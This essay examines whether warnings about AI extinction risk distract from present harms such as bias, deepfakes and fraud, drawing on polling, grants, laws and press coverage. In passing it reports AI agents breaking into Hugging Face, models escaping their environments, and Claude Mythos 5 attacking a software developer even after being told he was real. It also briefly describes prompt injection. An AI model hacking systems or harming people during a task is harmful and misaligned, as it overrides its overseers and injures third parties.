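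If existential risk was the least persuasive subject when people saw it next to the others, it is hard to believe that it was distracting them from the rest. But the method only compares messages with each other, so it can't show what people would have cared about if they had never heard of the risk of extinction.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week after Coxon's post than in the previous year. This casts some doubt on Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that warnings of extinction don't mobilize people, though some of the new interest may have come from the hacking incidents that summer.

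### News coverage

Fear of takeover is more likely to distract from present harms in news coverage than in people's private worries, because front pages have limited space. According to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025), people warning of broad, long-term and often theoretical dangers had been the focus of attention since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with daily headlines about loss of control or engineered pandemics.

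Ball complains about the quality of this coverage as well as the amount. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's model, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Few journalists asked how Evan Hubinger had arrived at a figure of more than 10%. In a later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames this on years in which the industry set the terms of debate and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

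Ball is right that journalists should have asked these questions. But harder questions would improve coverage of existential risk, and might well increase it.

Marcetic's essay contains some evidence against his own side. He published it on 24 September 2026, when the argument about extinction was at its height. CNN had run the story of the Chinese ship six days earlier, and two reports he cites about AI's effect on students had appeared in the New York Times on 15 September and the Washington Post on 22 September. A few articles can't show that coverage of present harms held up overall, but editors were evidently still commissioning it.

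### Searches, followers and grants

To assess the distraction claim, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on evidence that the AI governance researcher Grunewald gathered in late 2023, after that year's first wave of warnings. Grunewald is closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He looked at government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the parallel with environmental campaigning, and considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

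Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, who leads the messaging service Signal, all criticize doomsday talk, and all gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the warnings of spring 2023. Many of those followers may have come to hear them argue about extinction, though, so the faster growth is poor evidence of interest in bias.

The search results were mixed. Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those about AI ethics fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most of the other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. He acknowledged that his model left out other likely causes,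 so interest in existential risk may not have caused these changes.

His figures on grants are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

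Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect what they thought before the warnings. The sums might also have been larger without the warnings. But a strong and fast distraction should have reduced someone's funding, and these groups' funding rose. Also, a donor who cares mainly about human extinction would not necessarily have funded research on hiring software instead.

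The comparison with environmental campaigning is the least conclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has taken attention from it. Air pollution's share of deaths has fallen over three decades in rich and middle-income countries, but we can't tell from the trend whether it would have fallen faster if climate change had drawn less attention.

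### Four effects on politics

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the political form of the distraction claim from what critics have said in the media. On their account, talk of existential risk has four effects, and these effects distract from present harms:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
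- Political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but tobacco and energy executives also became prominent, and they did so by playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that money and power explain this prominence better than the fear does.

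They are less convincing about how companies frame debate. They point out that Google's chief executive called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks to regulators. One apology for a public embarrassment doesn't show what a company prefers to talk about, and a company that silenced its staff could still use distant dangers to draw attention away from present harms.

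They cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

They judge the distraction claim largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present systems might prioritize removing bias from training data, which might do nothing about existential risk.

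Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but the paper addresses its own version of the argument and says it isn't trying to capture exactly what any particular critic believes. Critics would also need only one of the four effects to make their case.

### Laws since 2025

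Some of this evidence soon went out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing both its measures on bias and its safety tests for powerful models. That September, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk after all. But governments also kept making rules about present harms.

| Law | What it covers among present harms | What it covers among extreme risks |
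|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, especially with children and suicidal users | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Little directly | Mass casualties, very costly damage and loss of control |
| EU AI Act (first rules in force in 2025) | Social scoring, manipulation, emotion recognition at work | Severe risks from the most capable general models |

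Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other, so one government could attend to both kinds of danger at once. But four laws are not a representative sample, and they can't show what legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a national version of SB 53 and a similar New York law, RAISE. It would require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would add an emergency power to shut systems down. These measures mainly protect against catastrophe, though incident reports could also expose smaller harms.

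A British decision in 2025 gives the distraction claim some support. In February, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which had limited staff, had openly dropped bias, a present harm. But the serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as biological weapons, so other present harms gained attention.

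That summer, the European Union invited AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the extreme risks. People who suspect that AI companies would rather discuss catastrophe than copyright can cite xAI's choice, but other leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the whole code.

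Efforts to address present harms have also suffered setbacks for reasons unrelated to extinction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It wanted to make European business more competitive and said the technical standards weren't ready. Trump revoked Biden's order because he considered it a burden on innovation. A campaigner against biased software probably has more to fear from politicians who want fewer rules than from those who worry about superintelligence.

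### Who gets the blame

Ball also argues that talk of dangerous machines misdirects responsibility. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the press widely reported that a model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal acting alone. An outside report commissioned by OpenAI described the agents as though they were staff, with "coordinators" and "recruiters" who carried out "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that nobody framed the corporations as the responsible investigators, with norms and ethics to observe.

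The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the incident more plainly: "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." By her account, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

Research on language makes Ball's charge plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews how people come to treat AI systems as human-like, and argues that the way we describe these systems affects how we understand them. Even an ordinary verb can have this effect, since writing that ChatGPT "says" something presents the program as a speaker with intentions. It would take an experiment to find out whether people who read about a "rogue" model blame the company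 less.

People can blame the company and still accept that the agent behaved badly. If a zoo leaves a gate open, the zoo is responsible for what the tiger does, but the neighbors still need to know that the animal is dangerous. Better security would have kept Claude Mythos 5 away from the software developer it attacked, but weak security does not explain why the model carried on in replays after researchers had told it that the developer was real.

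Warnings of takeover could also make companies easier to hold responsible for present harms. In many countries, courts deciding whether a company was negligent ask whether it could have foreseen the harm. If a company's chief executive has publicly warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, the company would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into a server.

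### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

People who make the distraction claim often add that the warnings are good for business. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this charge. Companies might warn of extinction to advertise their software, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of routine office work. They might do it to draw press attention away from plagiarism and water use. Or they might want regulations that only large, well-connected companies can satisfy.

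The charge about regulation is the most serious economically. If an annual safety audit cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $20 billion a year, but half from a start-up with $20 million. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small companies, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small, specialized model that escapes these duties might be just as dangerous, which Newsom gave as a reason for his 2024 veto.

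Alexander thinks all three versions are clearly false. He first points to experts with no company to promote. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics, and more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, who turned to campaigning, both warn of catastrophe. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company.

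He then shows that some executives said the same things before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, took part in a long recorded discussion of how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organizations could cooperate instead of racing. The New Yorker reported that he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

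This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, but not that every executive does. The story about Brockman, if Hedley remembered it correctly, suggests that leaders of the same company can have very different motives.

Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be stupid. This argument has considerable merit, since the warnings have brought AI companies trouble, including demands for a pause and an antitrust lawsuit. Swoboda and colleagues also think that frightening people about the future would be a risky way to avoid regulation now.

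But sincere people can distract others too. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. He takes his point from Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and says that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Alexander refutes the accusation of conspiracy, but such claims can create a smokescreen without one. Companies can also use a sincere warning for publicity. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, notes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI's account of the hack struck one software engineer as marketing, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic love "playing the doom card". He still thought the hack showed that such models put serious pressure on cybersecurity.

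### Money on the other side

The industry also pays people to argue that the dangers are exaggerated. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. One was that effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much AI safety research, is a "doomer cult". Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as Leading the Future, which the AI industry supports.

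Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to help elect politicians who favor light regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among its main backers. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards, so AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the argument.

Johnston chose his accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his collection can't show what share of all criticism comes from people with a financial interest. He found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype. He also concedes that many well-funded groups promote the warnings.

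Executives at AI companies have also made the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's attention. Both the warnings and the distraction claim can suit AI companies, so a company's interest in either is a reason to check it carefully rather than dismiss it.

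### Neglect of ordinary security

Some people in cybersecurity, including Zack Korman, argue that talk of doom leads the AI companies that issue such warnings to neglect ordinary security.

In *AI safety vs security*, Alderson uses "safety" to mean alignment, or whether a model is willing to do things it shouldn't, and "security" to mean whether it can get out of the environment where its developers put it. He had expected ordinary users to set up those environments badly, but was surprised when leading AI companies did. He suspects that the models' escapes reveal something about how these companies think about security.

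Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning". According to *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026), he objected that the scenario assumes three decades of defenses, including divided networks, monitoring and the teams that break up botnets, would be absent or fail. He also saw no credible explanation of how one swarm could seize and hold so many different kinds of system.

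Brenner adds that an exaggerated claim gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the real danger. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was serious enough without exaggeration.

Policymakers may leave out the security specialists too. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that when Hinton and others briefed senators about AI's dangers in mid-September, nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* describes a related problem. If "AI security" comes to mean protecting leading companies from hostile states, people may neglect attacks on the AI systems everyone else uses. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI system that reads them may obey.

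The companies' security was poor in places, but it is harder to show that fear of doom was the cause. Haste explains it at least as well, and companies that never mention extinction also leave servers unprotected. A company that really expects a machine to try to escape has more reason than anyone to secure its systems. Korman's argument would be stronger if companies that talk less about doom turned out to have better security. That would be hard to establish, because companies that say little about danger may also disclose fewer of their security failures.

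### Distraction in the other direction

Present harms could also distract people from the risk of takeover. They have victims who can testify and sue, and images that can be shown on television. A takeover would have none of these until it was too late. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2, while California needed a second attempt to pass a law on catastrophic risk from AI.

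Hoes and Gilardi's design could also test this, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their paper focuses on whether existential risk distracts from present harms. People in every group already considered immediate harms more likely.

Trippenbach and colleagues would make use of that preference. They take the danger of extinction seriously, but they want campaigners to lead with jobs and children because those subjects move people. They hope this will create demand for regulation that also reduces the extreme risks. It might, but voters who demand action on chatbots and children may get a law limited to those subjects and then lose interest. A campaign that hid its main purpose would also deserve some of the suspicion that Ball directs at the industry.

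Work on present harms and work on takeover conflict least where one measure helps with both. If companies had to report incidents within days, the Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach months earlier. Patients whose records are at risk need that rule, and so does anyone watching for early signs of a takeover. Better security, outside inspectors and legal protection for whistleblowers also serve both groups. Requiring people to check AI-generated intelligence before acting on it might have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship sooner, and Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear.

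Other measures help with only present harms or only takeover. Removing bias from training data won't stop an agent from copying itself to another server, and a limit on the largest training runs won't help someone whom an existing program has wrongly refused a loan. Where money or staff are short, people have to choose between these measures, and the right choice depends on how large the risks are. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the size of the risks.

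### Evidence that could settle the institutional question

Researchers could still test whether institutions do less about present harms when people talk about extinction. Coxon's post is useful because he chose the date, and no parliament or foundation had planned around it. Researchers could sort every AI bill and hearing in the 50 American states by subject, before and after 8 September 2026, and compare states where the warnings got heavy coverage with similar states where they got little. If hearings on bias and fraud grew by 10% in the first group and 40% in the second, that would be good evidence of distraction, even though both increased. They could repeat the comparison for the warnings of spring 2023, which have had longer to affect laws.

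To test whether fear of takeover draws money away from present harms, researchers would need to follow the same funders over several years and see the applications they rejected as well as the grants they made. Work on present harms loses money if a foundation moves half its AI budget from bias to extinction, but not if a new donor pays for the work on extinction. To test whether it draws press coverage away, researchers should measure both the number of articles on present harms and their share of all AI coverage, because the share could fall while the number rises.

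Regulators' staff records might be the most revealing evidence on whether fear of takeover distracts from present harms, since an investigator who spends a day on one case can't spend it on another. The AI Security Institute's records from before and after February 2025 would show where the people who had worked on bias went, and whether anyone elsewhere in the British government took over their work.
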